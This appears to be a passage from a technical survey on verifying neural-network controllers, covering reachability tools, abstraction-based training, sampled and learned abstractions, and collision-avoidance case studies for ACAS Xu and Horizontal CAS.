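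Preserving the relationships does not always prevent the growth, because a wider set makes the network harder to bound, and a looser bound widens the next set. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this by applying Polar, a tool that uses Taylor models, to a plant with two state variables. The error interval for the network grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth. Starting from smaller sets reduces the error, but the tool must repeat the analysis for each one.

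### Results for neural controllers

The ARCH competition has a category for closed loops with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest edition, which had four tools and 12 benchmarks with between two and twelve state variables. One tool, CORA, proved the required property in 14 of 23 instances, disproved it in seven and left two undecided. It runs random simulations first. If one violates the property, CORA confirms the violation with a set-based calculation, because ordinary simulation is not sound.

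| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA's result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | Proved | 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Proved | 33 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Disproved | 6.8 s |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | Proved for a smaller starting set | 227 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | Proved | 412 s |
| Robot navigation, training on sets | 4 | 30 | Proved | 2.3 s |
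| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Undecided | 95 s |

The number of state variables matters less here than it does for a grid. CORA handled the twelve-dimensional quadrotor in about half a minute but failed on the four-dimensional docking task, where the calculated set grew very rapidly even though simulated runs looked stable. The docking task has a wide range of starting positions, and its controller has two layers of 256 neurons. That controller was trained by reinforcement learning, whereas many of the other networks learned by imitating an existing controller.

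The two navigation controllers have the same structure, and both were trained with reinforcement learning. One was trained on individual states, and CORA could verify it only by repeatedly splitting sets. The other was trained on whole sets of states, which made the proof about 180 times faster. Engineers who can still retrain a controller may therefore speed up verification more by changing the training than by buying a faster computer.

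Most of the proofs cover small starting sets. For CartPole, CORA reduced each variable's range to 40 per cent of that specified, leaving less than 3 per cent of the original volume. In the cruise-control benchmark, each car's starting speed varies by 0.2. Covering a range 100 times as wide for both cars would take 10,000 such proofs, or about nine hours if each took as long as the first.

Some results also cover less than the benchmark's full specification. In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot may choose among several accelerations at each step. CORA used one fixed rule for choosing the acceleration in each of its eight instances, so the three instances it proved do not cover every permitted choice. Another tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its action continuously, but a digital controller holds each action until the next control step.

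### Giving the network only the cell

The alternative is to choose, before training, a controller design that is easy to analyse. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) places a converter between the plant and the network. Suppose a car has position 0.19 and velocity 0.01. The converter finds the cell containing this state and gives the network the cell's limits, [0, 0.2] for position and [0, 0.02] for velocity. Every other state in the cell produces the same four numbers and therefore the same action.

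A(C) now contains a single action, which the verifier finds by running the network once. The verifier needs no bounds on the neurons, and the network can be of any size or type. The method doubles the number of inputs but otherwise leaves standard training algorithms unchanged. Kresse and colleagues use the same principle in their networks, which round their inputs.

Jin and colleagues tested the method on four tasks and stopped each search at 10 million cells:

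| Task | State variables | Property | Cells searched | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Stay within 90 degrees of upright | 1,100 | 2 s | Proved |
| Mountain Car | 2 | Exceed a set speed near one position | 1.3 million | 19 min | Proved |
| CartPole | 4 | Keep pole and cart within limits | 10 million | 4.1 hours | Unfinished |
| Four-car platoon | 7 | Avoid collisions | 10 million | 6.0 hours | Unfinished |

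They describe the last two properties as verified on part of the state space, but the search didn't finish, so for a guarantee the result counts as "unknown". They completed a CartPole proof on a coarser grid after raising the limit on the pole's angle from 12 to 12.6 degrees. The proof took 13 minutes and used about 510,000 cells. With the original limit, the check failed on the same grid, possibly because of a false alarm.

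The method can also allow for a disturbance by widening the box of next states. For Mountain Car, a disturbance of 0.0001 in position tripled the number of cells and increased the time to about an hour.

Verification takes less computation with larger cells, but the reward may fall because the network has to take the same action in states that call for different ones. Finer cells led to higher rewards on Mountain Car and CartPole, but not on the pendulum. With the finest cells tested, all four controllers eventually achieved about the same reward as conventionally trained ones.

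*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) uses counterexamples to choose the cell sizes. It trains on coarse cells, checks the properties, splits the cells where a check fails, and resumes training. It doesn't test whether a counterexample is real, so some splits may be unnecessary. The experiments covered six control tasks with two to four state variables. The properties included safety requirements, some covering only a fixed number of steps, and goals such as "the car eventually reaches the hilltop".

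All 16 combinations of network and property passed the check. For comparison, they trained conventional networks and analysed them with Verisig 2.0, a reachability tool, which verified eight of the 16. Six of the other eight involved properties that Verisig does not support, so the gap overstates the difference in precision.

The new networks earned at least as much reward as the conventional ones in eight of ten comparisons. In the other two, both on a task called B2, their average reward was 3 points lower (−29 versus −26, and −27 versus −24). One round of verification took an average of 1.2 seconds for the pendulum, the fastest task, and 54 minutes for CartPole, the slowest.

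When the Mountain Car network grew from 16 to 200 neurons per layer, the time to check that the car reaches the hilltop rose only from 27 to 29 seconds. Verisig's time for the conventional networks rose from 46 seconds to over an hour.

### Calculating the plant's transitions

Using one action per cell removes the network's error within the cell, but the verifier must still over-approximate the plant's motion. In the eight-cell example, the policy takes the same action for every state between 1.5 and 2, yet the next states range from 0.7 to 1.5 and touch two cells. If the verifier calculates too small a range, it can miss a transition.

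The proof in *Learning on Abstract Domains* uses the exact minimum and maximum change of each state variable over the cell. The proof is correct if the program finds those values, but Jin, Zhang and colleagues do not explain how the program does this. The calculation may be easy for a simple formula, but it is hard for a complicated plant.

Trainify finds the minimum and maximum with SciPy, a general-purpose scientific library. A numerical optimiser can return a merely local optimum or stop slightly short of the true one. Either error makes the box of next states too small unless the tool adds a proven margin, and the paper mentions no such margin.

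In the paper's own Mountain Car example, the box is too small. The cell covers positions p from 0 to 0.2 and velocities v from 0 to 0.02, and the action is 0.001. The next velocity is:

v + 0.001 − 0.0025 × cos(3p)

The paper gives 0.0165 as the upper limit, but at p = 0.2 and v = 0.02 the formula gives about 0.0189, so the box leaves out a state that the plant can reach. The mistake removes a transition only if a cell boundary lies between the two values. The proofs for the 16 controllers need a sound calculation of the transitions, but the mistake does not show that any of the controllers is unsafe.

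Trainify's soundness theorem does not cover this step. It takes the original graph of cells as given and concerns a later simplification that merges cells differing only in variables irrelevant to the property. The graph also assumes a plant without disturbances. In simulations with noisy state readings, the Trainify controllers lost reward more slowly than conventional ones, because a small error often leaves the reading in the same cell. Near a boundary, however, a guarantee would have to allow for the neighbouring cell's action.

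Tian and colleagues use a safer calculation in their tool, BBReach. They build the conversion to cells into the network as a fixed first layer. During verification, BBReach cuts the current set of states along the cell boundaries and runs the network once for each piece. It then uses a library for rigorous arithmetic to enclose the plant's motion in a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an error interval. The interval covers whatever the polynomial misses, including between control steps. Finally, BBReach merges neighbouring boxes to limit their number, which enlarges the set slightly but cannot remove a reachable state.

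BBReach verified all 28 of its test networks, on seven tasks with two to six state variables. In each task, the property to verify was that the system reaches a goal while avoiding unsafe regions. Single-core times ranged from one second to a little over two minutes. Polar verified 24 conventional networks of the same sizes, and Verisig, which could not handle the 14 that used ReLU, verified 11. For the largest cruise-control network with smooth activation functions, BBReach took 15 seconds on one core, Polar 11 minutes and Verisig 44 minutes. Polar was faster on several small networks. Training with the extra layer took a few seconds longer, and the controllers earned comparable rewards.

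These comparisons measure training and verification together, because BBReach analysed different networks from the other two tools. BBReach cannot verify a conventional network that is already trained. Adding a converter to such a network would create a new controller, which might perform worse and would need its own tests. An auditor given a finished controller must therefore bound the original network, while a team still designing one can choose either approach. Verification with fine cells still takes a lot of computation, and Tian and colleagues warn that the number of boxes can grow exponentially in the worst case.

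## How sampling and learned models void the guarantee

Calculating a sound set of successors for every cell takes a lot of computation and requires equations for the plant. A shortcut is to simulate the plant from a few points in each cell and add transitions only to the cells where those simulations end. The resulting graph can miss transitions from states that weren't simulated, so the checker may report that an unsafe controller is safe.

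### A fault between the samples

Take the plant from the worked example again:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, with |wₜ| ≤ 0.1

As before, x may start anywhere from −2 to 2, and the system is unsafe when |x| exceeds 2. The policy should output −1 whenever x is above 0.5. Suppose training has left a fault that makes the policy output +1 when x is between 1.20 and 1.30.

To find the successors of the cell from 1.0 to 1.5, a tool simulates the closed loop from four evenly spaced points. It even allows for every disturbance at each point:

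| Sample | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | −1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 1.167 | −1 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 1.333 | −1 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 1.500 | −1 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

These states and the successors of the other cells are all safe, so the tool passes the controller. But from x = 1.25 the next state is 1.2 × 1.25 + 1 = 2.5, give or take 0.1, so the plant fails in one step.

Three samples would have exposed the fault, because they fall at 1.0, 1.25 and 1.5. More samples narrow the gaps, but a designer can't tell how many are enough without knowing how narrow a fault can be. Random testing would do better here. The fault affects 2.5 per cent of the starting range, so 200 random starts would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time, whereas the fixed grid misses it every time the tool repeats the analysis.

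A sound abstraction uses the full set A(C), which here contains both −1 and +1. Under +1, the cell leads to states between 2.1 and 2.9, so the checker flags it. Splitting the cell at 1.20 and 1.30 then shows that the alarm is real, since every state strictly between those points moves to a state between 2.34 and 2.66.

### Keeping a ball in the air

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) builds shields from sampled transitions. Its main example is a bouncing ball with two state variables, height and velocity. The ball starts at rest 7 to 10 metres up and keeps between 85 and 97 per cent of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds the controller decides whether to hit it, but a hit works only at a height of 4 metres or more. The ball is unsafe, or "dead", when it is within a centimetre of the ground and moving at 1 metre per second or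 less.

For each cell and action, the program simulates 0.1 seconds of motion from an n × n grid of evenly spaced points in the cell, using the weakest rebound when the ball bounces. It then discards every cell from which no action keeps the ball in the remaining cells, and repeats this until there are none left to discard. The shield permits only actions that keep the ball in the cells that remain.

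Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield that is safe on the graph of cells is also safe on the plant. Their theorem is about the exact graph, which has a transition wherever any state in one cell can reach any state in another. Calculating that graph can take a very long time even for the ball, and for plants with more complicated equations no algorithm can always do it. The program therefore computes an under-approximation, a graph that may lack some of the real transitions, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. They acknowledge that "hard safety guarantees are out of reach".

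Each shield was tested over a million runs in which the controller it restricted chose actions at random. For comparison, shields were also built with JuliaReach, a reachability tool that over-approximates the ball's motion.

| Cell width | Source of the transitions | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 samples per cell | 2 minutes | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 16 samples per cell | 2 minutes | No unsafe run |
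| 0.02 | 256 samples per cell | 11 minutes | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 16 samples per cell | 19 minutes | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, coarse time step | 24.5 hours | No shield for the starting state |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, fine time step | 41 hours | Safe by construction |

The unsafe run in the top row comes from a shield that was safe on its own graph. In the other sampled rows, a million runs without a failure show with 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 5 in a million. (The paper's table for the ball gives 1 in a million, which would require about five million runs without a failure, while its tables for other plants give the correct figure.) At two minutes a run, a rate of 5 in a million would still mean about one failure every nine months of continuous play.

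In a separate test with 100 million random states, sampled graphs with three samples per variable predicted the next cell more than 99 per cent of the time, for cells up to 1 unit wide. But even a 1 per cent error rate would mean about a dozen unpredicted steps in a two-minute run of 1,200 decisions. Most such steps are harmless because the ball lands in a cell that is also safe. Brorholt and colleagues similarly explain that their shields work in practice because an abstraction often tolerates small errors in its transitions. However, the accuracy rate does not show whether the few wrong predictions include a step that leads to failure.

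In the paper's voltage converter example, with grid cells 0.05 wide, two samples per variable produced a shield, and a million runs under it were all safe. Three or four samples per variable revealed more transitions, which ruled out any shield that could protect the starting state on that grid. The two-sample shield existed only because its graph lacked those transitions. It may well be safe, since finer grids did yield shields, but the calculation that produced it does not show this.

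The converter also shows that an "unsafe" verdict from a sampled graph isn't a proof either. Each sampled transition is real, but a path that joins several of them can be spurious, meaning the system can't actually follow it. A sampled graph can therefore both miss real failures and raise false alarms.

### Random draws in Uppaal Coshy

*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) turned the method into an automatic tool for the modelling system Uppaal. The tool still places its starting points on a regular grid, but it now simulates from each point m times with random values drawn by the simulator, instead of looking for the worst random outcome. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss some rare behaviour.

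The ball experiment used 1.43 million cells, with nine starting points in each and m = 1. With the damping of the 2023 model, a ball that hits the ground at 10.3 metres per second rebounds at between 8.76 and 9.99 metres per second. It needs 8.86 metres per second to climb back to 4 metres, and if it doesn't reach that height, the controller can never hit it again. About 8 per cent of the possible rebounds are too weak, and nine random draws miss all of them about 45 per cent of the time. The cell then looks safe although the ball may already be lost. Neighbouring cells partly make up for this, because a falling ball usually has several possible successor cells, and a warning in any one of them is enough to rule out the earlier cell.

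The tool built the ball's shield in 218 seconds. A controller trained with the shield had no failures in 10,000 two-minute runs, which puts the failure rate between 0 and 0.00053 per run with 99 per cent confidence. The upper bound is equivalent to one dead ball in about 63 hours of play.

The tool also uses samples to decide which cells are safe to begin with, although this step is exact when the safety property refers to a discrete error state, as it does for the ball. Users' choices can make the tool miss behaviour too. They can leave variables out of the grid, and the paper warns that a careless omission can make the shield unsound. They can also count every state outside the grid as safe.

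A shield that takes minutes to build instead of 41 hours is still useful as a candidate for verification. Brorholt and colleagues suggest using formal methods to verify such shields after they are built. A sound tool would then need to check only the actions the shield permits, in the cells the plant can reach under the shield.

### Covering the gaps with a Lipschitz constant

For many plants, a sampled abstraction becomes sound if the tool enlarges each sample's successor to cover the successors of the states around the sample. The size of the enlargement comes from a Lipschitz constant L. Under the same action and disturbance, two states a distance d apart have successors at most L × d apart.

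In the worked example L is 1.2. The four samples in the cell from 1.0 to 1.5 are 1/6 apart, so every state in the cell lies within 1/12 of a sample. The tool must therefore enlarge each successor by:

1.2 × 1/12 = 0.1

Under the action −1 and without disturbances, the samples lead to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Enlarging each by 0.1 covers the range from 0.1 to 0.9, and the disturbance extends this to between 0 and 1. The exact range is 0.1 to 0.9, so the result is sound but slightly too wide.

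One sample per cell can be enough. The method of Reissig and colleagues, for example, follows only the centre of each cell. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) describes a version that draws a ball around the centre's successor, with a radius of L times the cell's largest half-width. More samples help mainly with curved motion, where one large ball would cover many states the plant cannot reach.

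If the samples come from a real machine, each one already contains an unknown disturbance. One recorded step may have had a disturbance of +0.1, and another step from the same state could have −0.1, so a deterministic bound has to add 0.2 for the disturbance instead of 0.1.

This repair works only for a fixed action, so it does not expose the faulty policy. All four samples use the action −1, and their enlarged successors reach no further than 1, while the real plant goes from 1.25 to 2.5. The closed loop has no Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small step across 1.20 changes the next state by 2. The tool must first bound the network over the whole cell to obtain A(C), using methods such as linear relaxation, and then enlarge the plant's successors separately for each action in A(C). Under +1, the enlarged successors lie between 2 and 3, so the tool flags the cell.

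A network with a continuous output does have a Lipschitz constant, but it may be too large to be useful. Suppose the output rises from −1 to +1 as x increases by 0.01, a slope of 200. The constant for the closed loop is then about 1.2 + 200, and keeping the enlargement to 0.1 takes about 500 samples per cell instead of four. With four state variables and the same spacing in each, each cell would need over 60 billion samples.

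Some plants also have states that jump, as the bouncing ball's velocity does when it hits the ground. If two balls fall almost side by side, one may bounce just before the controller's next decision and the other just after it. When the controller makes that decision, the balls are moving at similar speeds in opposite directions. A sound tool has to treat the bounce as a separate case, which is part of why JuliaReach took so long.

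### What learned abstractions can claim

Without equations for the plant, engineers can build the abstraction from recorded steps, each with a state, an action and the next state. As Hamel-De le Court and colleagues noted for shields, samples alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible. A further assumption must limit what happens between the samples, and the strength of the guarantee depends on that assumption.

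| Method | What it assumes | Final claim |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples alone | New states follow the sampling distribution | Probabilistic |
| Random samples and a Lipschitz constant | The constant is large enough | Conditional on the constant, with a stated confidence |
| Samples covering a full grid and a Lipschitz constant | The constant is large enough | Deterministic if the constant is valid |
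| Samples from a monotone plant | The plant really is monotone | Deterministic if the assumption is valid |
| Gaussian process | A smoothness bound or a prior distribution | Conditional on the bound, or probabilistic |
| Learned latent space with a Gaussian process | A smoothness bound and an accurate learned model | Conditional on both, with a stated confidence |
| Intervals for transition probabilities | A Lipschitz constant and independent noise | A bound on a probability, with a stated confidence |

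*Random samples.* *Symbolic Abstractions From Data* (2021) learns an abstraction with a probably approximately correct guarantee, the kind that already appeared for tests of whole policies. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, explain that such an abstraction may be wrong on a small part of the state space. They give a formula for the number of random samples N that keeps this part below a share ε, except with probability β, when the method fits k quantities to the data by convex optimisation:

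N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + k)

With k = 7, ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, this bound requires about 60,000 samples. Raising the confidence adds few samples because β appears inside a logarithm. But making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many samples, and no finite number of samples brings ε to zero.

ε measures a fraction of states, not of runs, so a small ε does not imply a small risk of failure. In the worked example, 0.1 per cent of the range from −2 to 2 is an interval 0.004 wide. If that interval lies where the closed loop usually settles, the plant may enter it in almost every run.

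*Samples and a Lipschitz constant.* Adding a valid Lipschitz constant removes ε, since the enlarged samples can cover the whole state space. Whether β remains depends on how engineers collect the samples. Samari and colleagues contrast two methods for plants with bounded disturbances. One places a sample in every cell of a grid, so its guarantee is deterministic. The other draws samples at random and might leave a gap, so its guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. For both, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to the survey, they are suited mainly to simulators, because putting a real machine into each of thousands of starting states is slow and costly.

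The constant itself often comes from data as well. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) learns a growth bound for each pair of a cell and an action, which limits how far apart the successors of the cell's states can be. If each bound is wrong with probability at most β, the whole abstraction is sound with a confidence of at least:

1 − (number of cells) × (number of actions) × β

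For a problem the size of the maze that Reissig and colleagues solved, with 91,000 cells and 49 actions, keeping the total risk below one in a million requires a β of about 2 in 10 trillion. Such a small β is practical because it enters the formula only through a logarithm. However, the formula also uses a Lipschitz constant that the method estimates from sampled trajectories, and it doesn't account for the possibility that this estimate is too low.

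The steepest slope between any two samples can never exceed the true constant and may fall far short of it, so the estimate may be much too low. For the faulty policy, the four samples give an estimate of exactly 1.2 for the closed loop, which has no such constant. A constant derived from physics, such as a limit on a motor's torque, does not have this weakness. If the only evidence for the constant is sampled slopes, the guarantee still relies on assuming that unsampled points behave like sampled ones, which the constant was supposed to make unnecessary.

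Knowledge of the plant's structure can replace the constant. A plant is monotone if a larger starting state always leads to a larger next state under the same action and disturbance. The plant in the worked example is monotone under the action −1, so the two ends of the cell from 1.0 to 1.5 determine the full range of next states, from 0.1 to 0.9. Samari and colleagues describe methods that use monotonicity to obtain deterministic guarantees, even from randomly placed samples. They also describe methods that use the known form of a plant's equations to work from only one or two recorded trajectories. The real plant must have the assumed structure, and the policy still needs a separate analysis.

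### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a function's value at a new point and also gives a standard deviation σ, which is small near the data and grows with distance from it. To build an abstraction, the tool enlarges each predicted successor by a bound on the prediction error. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, use a bound for data without noise that simplifies to:

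prediction error ≤ σ × B

B is an upper bound on the function's norm, which measures how rough the function is under the chosen model. If σ is 0.01 and B is 5, the prediction is off by at most 0.05. If B should have been 20, the error can reach 0.2, and the abstraction may omit transitions that the real system can make. The inequality is deterministic, but it holds only if B is a valid bound. Engineers can derive B from a Lipschitz constant, but they then have to establish that constant.

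Other Gaussian-process methods are Bayesian. They treat the unknown plant as a random draw from a prior distribution over functions and calculate the probability that the abstraction is right given the data, so the result depends on how well the prior fits the plant. Samari and colleagues list examples of both kinds, so the use of a Gaussian process does not by itself determine whether a guarantee is deterministic. Model settings matter too: *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) describes finding valid error bounds as a significant challenge when the right settings are unknown.

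### Learned latent spaces

A grid over dozens of variables is far too large to search, so some methods first compress the state with an autoencoder. This is a pair of neural networks, one that reduces the state to a few numbers and another that tries to reconstruct the state from them. The compressed states form the latent space. According to Reed and colleagues, earlier methods for control in latent spaces typically had no guarantee of correctness and could classify an unsafe system as safe.

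Compression also causes missing transitions. Many full states share one compressed state but may have different successors, so a model that predicts a single successor for each compressed state leaves out the others. Reed and colleagues predict a set of successors by giving their Gaussian process an extra input that represents the lost information and letting that input take every possible value. They also restrict the design of the compressing network so that they can bound where it maps the unsafe regions.

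The largest test has 26 state variables: a robot's position in the plane and 24 simulated lidar readings. A controller trained by reinforcement learning uses them to steer the robot around obstacles to a goal. The method compressed these variables to two and proved the task for about 48 per cent of the latent space. Most of the remaining space is undecided or unsafe. That verdict is justified in at least one latent region, where one run ends safely and another does not. Training and abstraction took just under two hours.

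The theorem behind this result holds with confidence 1 − δ, where δ was one in 100,000. That confidence covers only the random sampling used to map regions into the latent space, not the bound B or the assumption that there was enough data to learn an accurate model. According to the paper, deterministic methods exist for the mapping step but are much slower.

The theory also requires the plant to be continuous, which is doubtful for lidar. When a beam moves past the edge of an obstacle, its reading jumps from the distance of the obstacle to the distance of whatever is behind it. No Lipschitz constant exists near such an edge, so more data would not help. The 48 per cent is therefore better evidence that the method scales than that this robot is safe.

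### Noisy data and two layers of probability

When the plant is noisy and the noise distribution is unknown, learned abstractions usually aim to bound a probability. In *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) start from recorded steps with unmeasured noise. They enlarge each recorded next state into a box, using a known Lipschitz constant times the distance to the farthest point of the cell. The box contains the next state of every point in the cell under the same noise draw. Counting how many boxes touch a target cell, and how many lie fully inside it, gives an interval for the probability of a transition to that cell.

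The test case was a car that must reach a parking area in a small maze. The grid had only 144 cells, each divided into nine parts, but the method used 200 million samples. Spread evenly, that is about 1,300 samples for each combination of a part and one of the 121 possible control inputs. All the intervals have to be right at once, so each must hold with very high confidence. Even a transition that never occurs in 1,300 samples therefore has an upper bound of about 1 per cent on its probability. When the cells were not divided, the boxes were so large that the final bound was useless.

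The result is a lower bound on the probability that the car completes its task, and the bound holds with at least 95 per cent confidence. Both figures depend on the Lipschitz constant. The method in the 2026 paper estimates the motion along each coordinate separately, which improves the bounds by up to 25 percentage points and cuts memory use by a factor of up to 23. But it assumes that the noise in one coordinate is independent of the noise in the others. A gust that pushes a drone sideways and tilts it at the same time would violate this assumption.

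## A full case: collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from another aircraft. An early prototype, made of 45 neural networks, is one of the most popular test cases for verifying neural controllers. Researchers have proved that a simpler, related system is safe. They have also found cases where the prototype fails to prevent a collision, and compared their search for such cases with millions of simulations.

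### A table compressed into 45 networks

Once a second, the system receives the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its bearing and relative heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advisory. It then gives the protected aircraft (the "ownship") one of five advisories: weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn, strong right turn, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn.

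Nobody trained these networks by reinforcement learning. The designers wrote a Markov decision process that penalises both collisions and unnecessary alerts. They then used dynamic programming to calculate a score Q for every advisory a in every state s of a grid. The calculation starts with all scores at zero and repeats this update:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ × (the average, over the possible next states, of the best score there)

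R is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. The resulting table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. The networks that imitate it take up about 3 megabytes, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020). Each network covers one of the five previous advisories and one of nine ranges of time to the loss of vertical separation.

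Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate the same kind of score from experience instead of a known model. In both cases the result is a fixed network that repeatedly picks the advisory with the best score as the aircraft move, so the closed-loop problem is the same. Comparing the networks with the table would not solve it, because the table balances the risk of collision against a penalty for alerts and does not rule collisions out.

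Most work on these networks checks properties of single decisions. The 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe still uses ten such properties, four for all 45 networks and six for one network each. One property requires a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes these properties as sanity checks that do not guarantee safety over time.

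### Horizontal CAS, cell by cell

Parts of the ACAS X family were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built a simpler open-source system called Horizontal CAS. It uses 40 small networks and fixes the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. The unsafe state is a near mid-air collision, which they define as the aircraft being less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart horizontally after losing vertical separation.

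They divided the intruder's relative position and heading into 74.1 million cells. For each cell, network and advisory, a verification tool determined whether the network could issue that advisory anywhere in the cell. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours. They then followed the reachable cells forward in one-second steps. The set of reachable cells stopped changing 115 seconds after the loss of vertical separation and contained no collision, so the proof holds for unlimited time.

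The proof shows that the aircraft are at least 1,046 feet apart, but only at whole seconds. The margin is large enough to cover the motion in between. The aircraft approach each other at no more than 385 feet per second and are never more than half a second from a checked time, so they stay at least 853 feet apart.

The other assumptions are harder to relax. The proof requires the ownship to turn at exactly the advised rate and the intruder to fly straight. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed slightly different turn rates, the abstraction reached a collision. They recalculated the table with a lower penalty for alerts and retrained the networks, which then tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second but gave more alerts. They could not prove safety for two aircraft of equal speed or with a 5 per cent error in the measured position. The position error also made analysing the networks take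 about a hundred times as long.

None of these failures shows that the controller is unsafe, and Julian and Kochenderfer attribute the equal-speed one to over-approximation.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the 45 original networks over their full range of speeds, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the ownship and up to 1,200 for the intruder. Bounding the networks over every cell of such a large space would be very slow, so they changed the controller and reversed the direction of the search.

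Bak and Tran change the controller by rounding the state it receives, a technique called state quantisation. They round the relative position, the ownship's heading and the two speeds, then calculate the network's inputs from the rounded values. An earlier technique, input quantisation, rounds each network input to a finite set of values, so a verifier can check single decisions by running the network on every combination. State quantisation keeps the cells in coordinates that suit the aircraft's equations of motion. As with the converter of Jin and colleagues, each cell has a single action, and the size of the network hardly matters.

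The search runs backwards from the unsafe states, a method called backward reachability. In the five-state vehicle example, it would start at "collision" and find that only "near, fast" leads there. Nothing leads to "near, fast", so the search would stop, having proved every other starting state safe. For the aircraft, it works as follows:

1. Take a small set of collision states, together with the advisory that was in force during the last second.
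2. Calculate every state from which that advisory leads into the set one second later.
3. Run the networks on each rounded state in this earlier set, and keep only those in which the controller really would have issued the advisory.
4. If a remaining state has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart (10 nautical miles), where encounters begin, report a path to collision. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 until no states remain.

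Step 2 is exact because, while the turn rate is constant, one second of flight is a linear transformation of the positions and velocities, which the program can invert. The search therefore avoids the false alarms that build up when a tool encloses each new set in a box. The set is enlarged only at the start, where straight edges replace the curved limits on the ownship's velocity.

To limit the number of collision states, Bak and Tran place the intruder at the origin, flying due east. This loses nothing, since only relative positions and headings matter. With cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, the collision states split into:

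4 positions × 11 ownship speeds × 12 intruder speeds × 240 headings × 5 previous advisories × 2 vertical cases = 1,267,200 partitions

The two vertical cases are level flight, with both aircraft at the same altitude, and a steady countdown to the loss of vertical separation.

If the search finds no path from any partition, the rounded system is safe at the checked instants. The proof uses the same induction as for forward search, but works backwards. If a run ended in a collision, its last state would lie in one of the partitions, and step 3 would keep every earlier state, so the search would reach the start of the run and report it.

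### Real collisions within a minute

The search found paths to collision in the rounded system, usually in less than a minute. Such a path might not exist in the original system, so Bak and Tran replayed each one from its starting state with the unrounded networks. If a replay is safe, their method halves the cell sizes in turn and searches again. Here the first replays already ended in collisions.

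In one of them, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second approaches from behind the ownship, which is flying at 114 feet per second. The ownship is already moving clear of the intruder's path, but the networks turn it back, and one minute after the start, the two aircraft are 254 feet apart. If both had flown straight from the printed starting state, they would have missed each other by about 4,300 feet.

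Another collision involves an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, where its measured bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. At that moment, the advice switches from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran suspect that the jump causes the collision. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) suggest a possible remedy in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, which is to give such networks the sine and cosine of each angle, neither of which jumps.

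Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors, an aircraft that responds instantly to commands, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These ideal conditions strengthen the evidence of danger because any realistic set of disturbances would include them. These networks therefore cannot be guaranteed safe over the full range of speeds. However, the result concerns an early prototype and does not show that the later ACAS Xu standard is unsafe.

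### What simulation found and missed

For comparison, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for each vertical case under the same ideal assumptions. They drew starting states evenly from the whole operating range.

| | Level flight | Countdown to loss of vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs per 1.5 million simulations | 17 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any unsafe simulation | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
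| Fastest ownship in a collision found by search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

In level flight, a single batch would almost certainly show that the system is unsafe. In the other case, 150 million simulations produced about seven collisions, so a single batch has a 93 per cent chance of containing none. By the rule of three, one batch with no collisions supports a failure rate of at most about 2 in a million.

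The simulations were also misleading about which speeds are dangerous. Their unsafe runs in level flight typically combined a very slow ownship with a very fast intruder, and the slowest intruder in any of them flew at 928 feet per second. In the collision that the search found, the intruder flew at 390 feet per second. An engineer who relied on the simulations might have set a minimum ownship speed of 500 feet per second and expected no more collisions, but the search found collisions with the ownship flying at well over 800.

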